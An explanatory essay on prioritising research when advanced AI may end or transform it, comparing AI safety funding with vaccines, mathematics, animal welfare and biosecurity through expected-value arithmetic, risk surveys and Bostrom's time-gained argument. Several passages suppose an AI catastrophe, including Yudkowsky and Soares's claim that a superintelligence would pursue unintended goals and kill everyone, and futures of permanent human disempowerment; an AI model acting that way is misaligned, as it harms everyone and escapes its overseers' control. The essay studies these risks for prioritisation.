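# Does AI risk decide the value of other research? Setting priorities across fields when AI may end or transform them

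## The question, and how research fields are compared

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to find out where additional money or work would do the most good. Foundations have to do this, as does anyone choosing a field to work in. Much of the explicit writing on method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Advanced AI has complicated these comparisons because a medical discovery is worth little if nobody survives to use it, and less than it seemed if AI would have made the same discovery a year later.

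Suppose a foundation has $10 million and three applicants. One wants to develop a new malaria vaccine, one leads a group working on an old conjecture in pure mathematics, and one studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing a disaster. A young scientist whom all three would hire faces the same choice about how to spend a career. Some people now think the third applicant should clearly get everything, because how AI turns out determines how valuable the other two projects are.

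### Comparing fields before AI comes into it

Research often fails, so the comparison has to account for probabilities. The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts handing out bed nets, which reduces malaria a little at a time, with inventing a vaccine, which might solve much of the problem at once. Its scoring treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction in the problem. The guide offers this equivalence only as a good approximation, and someone who dislikes gambling may prefer the guaranteed reduction.

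A foundation also funds only the next piece of work in a field, not the whole field. Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or researcher, and it can be low even in an enormously important field. In a talk that likened doing good to prospecting for gold, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) imagined a small deposit that is easy to dig and a large one that is harder. The first digger should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has priority depends on whether one person or the whole world is choosing. Easy opportunities also run out. In AI safety, he said, the first book on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was a pretty big deal compared with the 101st.

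Research adds a complication, because someone else might have made the discovery anyway. Cotton-Barratt argued in a separate piece on research priorities that the estimate has to compare what would happen with and without the extra investment.

The usual method breaks marginal value into three factors, an approach that 80,000 Hours credits to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Scale is how much good would come of solving the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars the problem already has, whatever its size: the fewer there are, the larger the proportion that one more adds. Multiplied together, they give the good done by one more unit of work. Here is the arithmetic for two invented problems, with sizes taken from the 80,000 Hours scoring tables:

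| | Large, crowded problem | Small, neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life saved annually if solved | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 10% |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
| What one more person adds to the effort | 0.01% | 1% |
| Share of the problem that person solves | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Years of healthy life saved annually | 100 | 1,000 |

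The problem a tenth of the size wins by ten to one, because the newcomer adds a hundred times as much to the effort under way. (The table assumes that small increases work in proportion. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks likely, one more person achieves about 1.4 times as much in both columns and the ratio stays where it is.)

80,000 Hours converts these products into scores, with two points for every factor of ten, so the two problems score 20 and 22. It considers a two-point gap a close call. It claims reasonable confidence that one problem is the better choice only when the gap reaches four points, a hundredfold difference.

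The middle factor is the most uncertain. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Nobody can measure this in advance for original research. Because the factors are multiplied together, a score near zero on one can make the total very low even if the others are high. Cotton-Barratt's example is the perpetual motion machine, which would be very valuable and which almost nobody is working on, but which is impossible to build.

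"Share of the problem solved" is also hard to apply to both the vaccine and AI safety. *Against neglectedness* points to problems where progress does little or no good until the end. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody, and making AI safe may be similar if any remaining error is enough for disaster. For such problems, the essay recommends valuing every percentage point at the average, because otherwise the last point would look absurdly valuable and all the earlier ones worthless. Progress can also be counted as a rise in the probability of finishing, which fits the expected-value scoring above. Both methods require a guess about how far off the finish is.

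### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed test, with three ways to pass:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
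- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of total wages.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.

He wanted a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. An AGI would very likely count as transformative, but a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might also count, even if it does nothing else well. This matters for anyone choosing between research fields, because AI could transform a science without being able to do most human jobs.

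Luke Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who met the definition imagined too small a change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much milder. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Two people with the same timelines (estimates of when transformative AI will arrive) may therefore be predicting different things.

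An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills most people or permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Aligned AI reliably does what its developers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good. For example, a perfectly aligned system could help a poultry company fit more hens into a shed.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that AI agents could not yet act alone for long enough to make a real loss of control possible, though that length of time was growing rapidly. That judgement aged quickly, because by May METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reached the limit of its measurements with a model that could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI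 Models*, 2026). No AI system has yet brought about change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### The argument

The simplest argument for moving everyone to AI work starts from the premise that AI will go either badly or well. If it goes badly, no one will be left to use the vaccine or read the theorem. If it goes well, an aligned and very capable AI will produce the vaccine and the proof anyway. The conclusion is that only work on AI matters, because the first two applicants make no lasting difference in either case.

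This argument leaves out any good a project does before AI arrives, and every future that is neither a disaster nor a golden age. It also gives no reason to think that work on AI will succeed, so even if two of the applicants are wasting their time, the third may be too.

In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to choose between causes, reconstructed the reasoning in three premises:

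1. The value of the future passes through the AI revolution, and work in other fields has no significant effect on the future apart from it.
2. If that is so, the only effective thing to do is to make the AI revolution go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research, does that.

The argument's conclusion is that direct work on AI is the only effective thing to do. The organisation, which reconstructed the argument to criticise it, conceded that this wording is too strong, since a person can think AI is the most important cause without thinking the others are useless.

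In the short version, the choice between disaster and golden age is an argument for premise 1. Premise 3 is a separate claim that the short version leaves out. Someone could accept that everything depends on AI and still fund work on animal welfare because they think it changes the values people build into AI. Premise 2 is ambiguous because of the word "effective". The premise could be that other work achieves nothing, or the much weaker claim that it achieves less per dollar.

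### Five projects

The argument sounds more plausible for some kinds of research than for others, so it helps to check it against particular cases.

Bed nets help prevent malaria by keeping mosquitoes off people while they sleep. Distributing them requires no discovery, and the benefit arrives within the few years that a net lasts. A new malaria vaccine has to be discovered, tested and manufactured before it brings any benefit. A proof in pure mathematics requires little except thought, which makes it the clearest case of work that a sufficiently able machine could take over entirely. The proof may also have no practical use for decades, or ever.

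A welfare campaign for hens presses companies and legislators for better conditions on farms. Knowledge about what hens suffer helps, but the campaign's success depends mainly on law, custom and its opponents' money. Limits on buying the materials for biological weapons make it harder to build one, even for someone who knows how.

Only the vaccine and the proof are research in the ordinary sense. The other three compete with research for the same donors and some of the same people, and AI affects them in different ways.

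### Undercutting and outweighing

AI can weaken the case for funding a project in two ways. It can undercut the project by making it worth less, either because a catastrophe destroys its benefits or because they would arrive anyway. The project can also be outweighed, which means that its value is unchanged but work on AI risk does more good with the same resources.

Let V be what a project would be worth if AI stayed as it is, k the fraction of that value that remains after accounting for changes in AI, and A the good the same money would do if spent on AI risk. Undercutting is the claim that k is well below 1. Money should move from the project to AI risk whenever A is greater than k × V, which can be true even if k is close to 1.

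Suppose the hen campaign would do 100 units of good. If AI doesn't affect that value (k = 1), but the same money would do 1,000 units of good in AI safety, the money should go to AI safety. If AI instead removes 70% of the campaign's value (k = 0.3), but the best AI project would do only 20 units of good, the campaign is still the better use of the money, because it would do 30 units.

The distinction became a point of dispute in the comments under the Rethink Priorities article. The article responded to the claim that AI makes other work useless or nearly so, and left the comparison of overall effectiveness out of scope. A critic agreed that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as before, but objected that the article had answered the wrong argument. In the critic's view, the main reason for favouring AI was always that AI is so important, and the article did not address that reason.

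Hayley Clatterbuck, replying for the authors, said they had wanted a specific and manageable question. She granted that their question would not matter if other projects were never undercut and always outweighed, but she doubted that this held generally. The critic, whose claim was less sweeping, answered that AI does undercut some projects, but that work on AI very plausibly outweighs nearly all of them, in which case undercutting would not change which work takes priority. The critic asked whether she thought AI was less weighty than people supposed, or that AI made other work more valuable. The critic was sceptical of the second possibility, since a project that looked great before anyone considered AI will not usually look much better afterwards.

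Clatterbuck thought there were probably cases of each. Some large interventions in factory farming or climate change might do huge good in places where AI won't help much. AI might also raise the value of certain projects, such as limits on biological materials. She suggested that these limits are currently a good bet but not a great one, because the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the materials becomes the main obstacle, and the limits look much better (k is greater than 1 in the notation above).

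The critic's argument is logically stronger. An example in which k exceeds 1 shows that AI can raise a project's value, but it contains no estimate of A, so it cannot show that the project beats work on AI risk. Clatterbuck's point does hold against a milder rule, proposed by another reader, that AI cuts the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90%. Clatterbuck accepted that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects, but she rejected a single discount for all of them because AI may also make some problems worse or raise the stakes of decisions taken now. The bed nets and the biological materials, for example, clearly should not get the same k.

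How much k matters depends on the size of AI work's initial lead. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 the scores from 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in developing countries, given the group's baseline assumptions. 80,000 Hours does not believe the largest gaps its method produces, partly because an extreme score may be an unnoticed mistake. But if the lead really were a thousandfold, the money would still go to AI even if the bed nets kept their full value or doubled it. If the lead were only twofold, a project whose value AI tripled would come out ahead.

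## How the chance of an AI catastrophe changes the value of other research

The more likely an AI catastrophe is, the more it reduces the value of a malaria vaccine, and a short formula gives the size of the reduction.

### The two-outcome model

Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe and V the value of the future without one. (How large V is, and whether it includes people not yet born, are separate questions.) If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is p × 0 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V.

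Suppose the vaccine would raise V by a fraction g. It adds gV if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one, so its expected value is (1 − p)gV. The AI safety project works on the other factor. If it lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, the future goes from (1 − p)V to (1 − p + d)V, a gain of dV. If the two projects cost the same, they tie when:

d = (1 − p)g

This example sets g at 1% to keep the arithmetic readable, though that is far more than any $10 million grant could achieve. If p is 10%, the AI project has to cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points, from 10% to 9.1%, to match the vaccine. If p is 90%, a cut of 0.1 points is enough.

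So a 10% risk of catastrophe reduces the value of the vaccine by at most 10%. In the notation of undercutting, k is at least 0.9 if we count only catastrophe. The reduction is smaller when people benefit before the catastrophe, as they would from bed nets handed out now, which will have worn out long before a disaster in 2040. Even if the vaccine's long-run value depends entirely on how AI turns out, the foundation may still be right to fund it. That dependence only gives the discount, 1 − p. To rank the projects, the foundation also needs to know how much d and how much g its money would buy.

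Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01V whether p starts at 10% or at 90%. A higher p lets the AI project match the vaccine with a smaller cut only because it makes the vaccine worth less. A higher p helps the AI project more if safety work removes a share of the risk instead of a fixed number of points, because there is then more risk to remove. On that assumption, the project matches the vaccine by removing 9% of the risk when p is 10%, and about 0.11% of it when p is 90%. But a large risk isn't necessarily easy to reduce. Somebody might put p at 90% because they think nobody has any idea how to align a superintelligence, in which case they should also expect one more researcher to achieve little.

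In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) said that researchers on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential) typically estimate that an effective project reduces that risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. For the foundation's $10 million, this gives a rough range for d of one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. At p = 10%, the vaccine would have to raise the value of the whole future by a similar fraction to be worth as much.

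Those figures also assume that the project works. Clatterbuck described a scenario that her colleague Laura Duffy modelled, in which a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all and, if it does, a 55% chance that the effect is good. If harmful effects were as large as helpful ones (Duffy made them smaller), the expected reduction in risk would be 2% of the headline figure. So p looks like a minor input. Raising it from 10% to 50% lowers the bar for AI work by a factor of 1.8, while the estimates of d span a factor of 100 even before allowing for failure.

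The two kinds of work are also complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. If p is 50% and V is 100, the future has an expected value of 50. Removing all the risk would add 50, and so would doubling V. Doing both would raise the expected value to 200, a gain of 150 rather than 100, because removing the risk adds twice as much once V has doubled. In general the two projects together add (1 − p)gV + dV + dgV, where the last term is the bonus for doing both. For a single grant the bonus is negligible, at less than 0.01% of V in the example with p at 10% and g at 1%. For the world as a whole it can be large, and it means that other research gains value as AI safety succeeds.

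*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a formula of the same form to argue against working on one factor alone. When value is the product of two factors, the action that most increases one factor is very unlikely to be the action that most increases the product.

### The same argument about nuclear war

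A nuclear war that ended civilisation would leave nobody to use the vaccine and nobody for AI safety researchers to protect. Let q be the probability of such a war, and assume that it is independent of p. The future is then worth (1 − p)(1 − q)V, and a project that cuts AI risk by d is worth d(1 − q)V. AI safety therefore depends on avoiding nuclear war in the same way that the vaccine depends on avoiding an AI catastrophe. Since preventing nuclear war also depends on avoiding an AI catastrophe, dependence alone cannot determine which of the two causes should come first.

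Rethink Priorities compared AI risk with nuclear risk in its 2025 article on AI and other causes, pointing out that few people want to halt all work except the prevention of nuclear war. It accepted that an AI catastrophe is much more likely, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons in the next hundred years and a 1 in 10 chance of one from unaligned AI. But it argued that this is a difference in degree and not in kind. It also granted that AI might deserve more attention because an AI catastrophe might be more complete than a nuclear one, and because the technology is still being developed, so working on it now may be like working on nuclear weapons in 1943.

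A difference in degree can still be large, as Ord's numbers show when put into the formula. Removing the whole AI risk would be worth 0.0999V and removing the whole nuclear risk 0.0009V, a ratio of 111 to 1. Nearly all of this comes from the AI risk being a hundred times larger. The dependence of each cause on the other only raises the ratio from 100 to 111, because AI risk reduces the value of nuclear work by a tenth while nuclear risk reduces the value of AI work by a thousandth. Someone who wants to put AI first can argue from the sizes of the risks, if the AI risk is also reducible, without claiming that everything depends on AI.

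Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He judged that nuclear risk had gone up because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear arms reduction had pulled out. He thought the changes in AI risk were mixed. He welcomed the attention from governments but worried that the largest companies were racing one another. AI had also shifted from game-playing agents to language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text, though it remains hard to make them act on those values. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much. *The Precipice* itself asks readers to take the estimates as orders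 of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes with approval.

Clatterbuck pointed out that the nuclear case is an example of a more general effect. When the background level of risk is high, averting any single catastrophe is worth less, because another may follow. On Ord's figures, AI safety still keeps about 96% of its value after allowing for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics (1 in 30). The loss would be much larger for someone who thought the coming century was dangerous in many ways at once.

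The risks may not be independent either. According to McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the risk from dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids builds up for as long as the world is vulnerable to them, while the risk from the first superintelligence comes in a single spike. An aligned superintelligence could then reduce the other risks. If this is right, AI safety work is worth somewhat more than its value in the formula, because it could also lower q afterwards.

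### Estimates of p

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every estimate of p is somebody's judgement. They range from about 0.1% to near certainty.

The largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One of its several differently worded questions about extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of AI catastrophe used here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)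 cites another result from 2023, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

The mean is far above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The median describes a typical researcher's answer. The mean is the right figure for someone who gives equal weight to every respondent's view, because the formula is linear in p. Using the mean lowers the estimated value of the vaccine by 16%, compared with 5% using the median.

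The answer depends a great deal on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly different version of the question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who go to such an event are probably already worried, and to differences in wording and two years of progress in AI.

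Organisers of forecasting exercises choose their participants more deliberately. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. That record suggests good judgement in general, but nobody has a record of predicting events of this kind.

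*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked about the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population in a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Respondents thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. In the rapid case, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including AI.

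These numbers only approximate p. The threshold of 10% is lower than "most people", which raises the figures, but the question leaves out futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, which lowers them. The choice of threshold can change the answer greatly. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 1 to 5% for the much larger catastrophe by the same year.

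The danger of mixing up thresholds is greatest with headline results like that of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025 and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" here included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A loss of that size would be terrible but would barely change V, so the figure is not a suitable value for p in the formula.

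Prominent individuals have also given estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, at 20%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds three recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

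Some of these people may disagree less than it seems. "Catastrophe" means extinction to some of them and a loss of control to others, and their forecasts cover three years, ten years or an indefinite period. They also assume different amounts of effort to prevent the disaster. McAleese points out that Ord's 10% already allows for serious work on the problem. McAleese's own guess was 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 with the safety research of that time, so both numbers could be right. Williams's 70% is likewise a warning about what happens if nobody acts, and someone who expects governments to step in could accept it and still hold a much lower p.

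Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their conclusion on argument rather than an average of opinions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would end up with goals its makers never intended, and would kill everyone in pursuing them. This claim is also conditional, since it makes p very high only if someone builds such a system.

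At the other end, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They have argued that probabilities like p are too unreliable to guide policy, and they don't offer an estimate of their own. They are right that the second digit of such an estimate is unreliable, and perhaps the first is too. But a foundation still has to choose among its three applicants, and if it funds the vaccine without any discount for AI, it is acting as though p were close to zero.

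*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% from 241 language models, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But language models learn from human writing, including many of the estimates above, so their agreement is at best weak evidence that 10% is correct.

The table puts some of these estimates through the formula, treating all of them as estimates of p despite their different definitions.

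| Estimate | p | Share of the vaccine's value that remains | Cut in AI risk that matches g = 1% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptical group | 0.12% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress | 2% | 98% | 0.98 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
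| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0.84 |
| Irving | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Yudkowsky | over 95% | under 5% | under 0.05 |

Irving's estimate of p is more than 400 times that of the sceptical forecasters. Moving from their estimate to his only halves the value of the vaccine, but it multiplies the most AI safety could achieve by more than 400, since removing the whole risk is worth pV. The disagreement over p is therefore mostly about whether AI work outweighs other research. It becomes a disagreement about undercutting only near the bottom of the table, where someone with Yudkowsky's estimate should think that a vaccine whose benefits are spread over the next century has lost nearly all its value.

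### More than two outcomes

So far V has been a single number, which assumes that all futures without a catastrophe are equally good. This understates the value of work outside AI. An aligned AI may well work for the poultry companies, so the hen campaign could still improve a future without a catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, a 60% chance of a mediocre future worth 40 in which factory farming continues, and a 30% chance of a good future worth 100 in which it ends. The average future without a catastrophe is worth 60, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.6. Moving one percentage point of probability from the mediocre future to the good one also gains 0.6. A campaign that permanently changes values or laws can therefore compete with AI safety work in value, even if it doesn't affect the chance of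 survival.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, takes this much further. He measures outcomes against the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future, if it survives, would be only 10% as good as the best. Both figures are close to his own views. Eliminating the 20% risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future, because it would add 20 percentage points to the probability of a future worth 10%. Raising the surviving future all the way to the best would gain 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even an improvement from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk. This follows from the tie condition, since a g of 25% and a 1 − p of 80% give a d of 20 percentage points.

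The figure of 36 depends on guesses about the chance of survival and the value of a surviving future. With a 65% chance of survival and a surviving future half as good as the best, the ratio in Forethought's comparison of the two problems is only 1.9 to 1. The low value for surviving futures rests on MacAskill's belief that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument surprisingly robust but criticizes excessive speculation about how the future will go.

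The other applicants also gain very little from this scale. MacAskill thinks that even a world free of its most glaring problems might be only slightly better than today's when measured against the best feasible future. On that view, ending malaria counts for very little. The work he recommends includes preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values, and settling the rights of digital beings. Much of it is about AI, though it isn't what most people mean by AI safety. The hen campaign might count as this kind of work if it changes how people, or the systems they build, treat animals in the long run. The case for bed nets rests mostly on the good they do now, which Forethought counts separately as near-term value.

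Preventing a catastrophe is also worth less than dV if the worlds that need saving are worse than average. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the surviving future is worth 19% of the best possible future. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and the surviving future is worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. If better algorithms could in principle get far more capability from the same amount of computation, AI may be more dangerous and the future it could produce may be more valuable.

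Some futures might be worse than extinction. Clatterbuck's examples are a miserable dictatorship run by AI and a world with even more factory farming. If such futures are likely enough, V shrinks towards zero, so reducing p achieves little, but steering away from the worst futures achieves a lot. If V were negative, reducing p would do harm. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that the surviving future is good on average. Most people probably believe this, but nobody has shown it.

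MacAskill and Forethought both acknowledge that the case for improving the future is weakest on whether anyone can do it. Everyone has a selfish reason to avoid being killed by AI, and a single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, whereas better laws on AI rights or the use of space require agreement from people who may have no interest in them. Forethought guesses that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times as neglected as securing survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so these two factors roughly cancel. It also guesses that the scale of the problem is about 100 times that of survival. Multiplying these estimates would put better futures far ahead, but Forethought claims only that the two priorities are at least comparable, which seems wise because every factor is a guess. New fields also take years to produce anything, and Forethought expects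 work on better futures to look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

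## The value of a discovery as time gained

The discount of 1 − p covers only the futures in which AI causes a catastrophe. The other half of the simple argument for moving everyone to AI work is that if AI goes well, it will produce the vaccine and the proof anyway. To work out how much this reduces a project's value, a foundation needs a way to value a discovery that would have come later without its money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), with pure mathematics as his main example.

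### Bostrom's argument

The chapter opens with a colleague's remark that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom calls this harsh but thinks there is some truth in it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, urged angry colleagues to keep reading, because Bostrom does not claim that prizewinning theorems are unimportant. He argues that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. If someone else would soon have solved the problem, the winner showed great skill but probably did the world little good.

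Bostrom allows that getting an answer even slightly earlier can be immensely valuable if people immediately put it to practical use or build on it in further theoretical work. In the second case, that further work must be both important and urgent. Bostrom then compares the value of the time gained with what a world-class mathematician could have achieved on a different problem.

A superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human minds, would be better at answering fundamental questions than anyone now alive. Bostrom therefore suggests leaving some of the eternal questions to "our hopefully more competent successors", while today's best minds work on making sure those successors exist. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 29*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, sums this up as working on time-sensitive problems instead of timeless ones. Finding a method for controlling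 a superintelligence is time-sensitive because the method has to exist before the superintelligence does, while an old conjecture will be just as interesting in 2100.

A footnote makes Bostrom's proposal much milder than the opening joke. He advises only that some of the best minds might want to switch "at the margin", so nearly every mathematician could stay in the field without contradicting him. He does not suggest that everyone should give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and he thinks it is probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity without any thought of usefulness.

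The advice also assumes that a good mathematician would be good at the other job, and that useful work on AI safety is already possible. One member of Grace's group thought engineers would be more useful if time really was short. Her notes quote Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another member replied that overpopulation would be easy to notice, but that it might not be obvious when safety research becomes feasible, and that this might happen too late.

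### The arithmetic

In the simplest version, a discovery is worth its yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years gained. Suppose the foundation's second applicant proves a theorem in 2027 that people would otherwise have proved in 2057. If the theorem is worth b per year, the proof is worth 30b, but only 5b if AI would have proved the theorem in 2032.

If AI instead causes a catastrophe in 2032, people use the theorem for five years and then nobody is left to use it, so the proof is again worth 5b. The benefit ends at the same date in both branches of the simple argument. In general, the years gained run from the discovery until people would otherwise have made it, AI would have made it, or a catastrophe happens, whichever comes first.

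This is much worse for the mathematician than the two-outcome model, in which a 10% risk of catastrophe removed at most a tenth of a project's value. If AI is certain to do one thing or the other in 2032, the fraction of value that remains (k) is 5/30, or one sixth, and it is one sixth whether p is 1% or 90%. A perfectly safe AI would undercut the theorem just as badly as a lethal one. (If there is a 20% chance that AI does neither before 2057, the expected gain rises from 5 years to 10, so a lot depends on how uncertain the dates are.)

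The vaccine does better, partly because b is so large. If a vaccine saved a hypothetical 100,000 children a year, having it five years early would save 500,000. The two branches are also no longer equal, because a child saved in 2030 may live another seventy years if AI goes well but only two if it doesn't, so the value depends on p again. The branches are exactly equal only when people use up the benefit year by year, as they do with a theorem.

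The simple formula leaves out replaceability, a complication mentioned in Grace's notes. If one mathematician proves the theorem in 2027, the person who would have proved it in 2057 can do something else, which frees someone else in turn. The formula therefore undervalues the 2027 proof if a human would otherwise have done the work. If AI would have done it, the early proof frees only some computing time.

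### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström thought Bostrom's view wise and balanced, but he also found a case that was awkward for it. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund had proved Parisi's conjecture, which concerns the average cost of the cheapest way to pair up two sets of items when each pairing has a random cost. Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof on the same day that Linusson and Wästlund announced theirs.

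For the sake of argument, Häggström assumed that the groups worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without either group the world would have waited another ten years. He called the second assumption plainly false and the third pure speculation. Under these assumptions, neither paper gained any time, since the other would have appeared that day anyway, yet together they gained ten years. Two things are often worth more together than separately, as in Häggström's example of a hot dog and a bun. The papers differ from that example because each one contains everything that people wanted.

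One possible fix is to judge each group by its expected contribution when it chose the problem. Suppose each has the same independent chance of succeeding by that day, and that the discovery takes another ten years if both fail. A group's work then brings the discovery forward only if that group succeeds and the other fails.

| Chance that each group succeeds | Expected years gained by one group, given that the other is working | Expected years gained by both together | Equal share for each |
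|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 4.95 |

Each group's contribution is now above zero. If each has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem, their separate contributions add up to 1.8 years out of a joint 1.9, so the paradox almost disappears. If each has a 90% chance, they add up to 1.8 years out of 9.9. The shortfall is always ten years multiplied by the chance that both succeed, so this repair works well for problems that each group is unlikely to solve, but badly for those that someone is nearly certain to solve.

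The last column instead divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each group adds when it joins, over every possible order of joining. For the finished proofs, whichever group joins first adds ten years and the other adds nothing, so each gets five and the total is right. This seems a fair way to split a prize, but it is a poor guide to choosing a problem. On Häggström's assumptions, the world would have lost nothing if either group had worked on something else, even though each is credited with five years.

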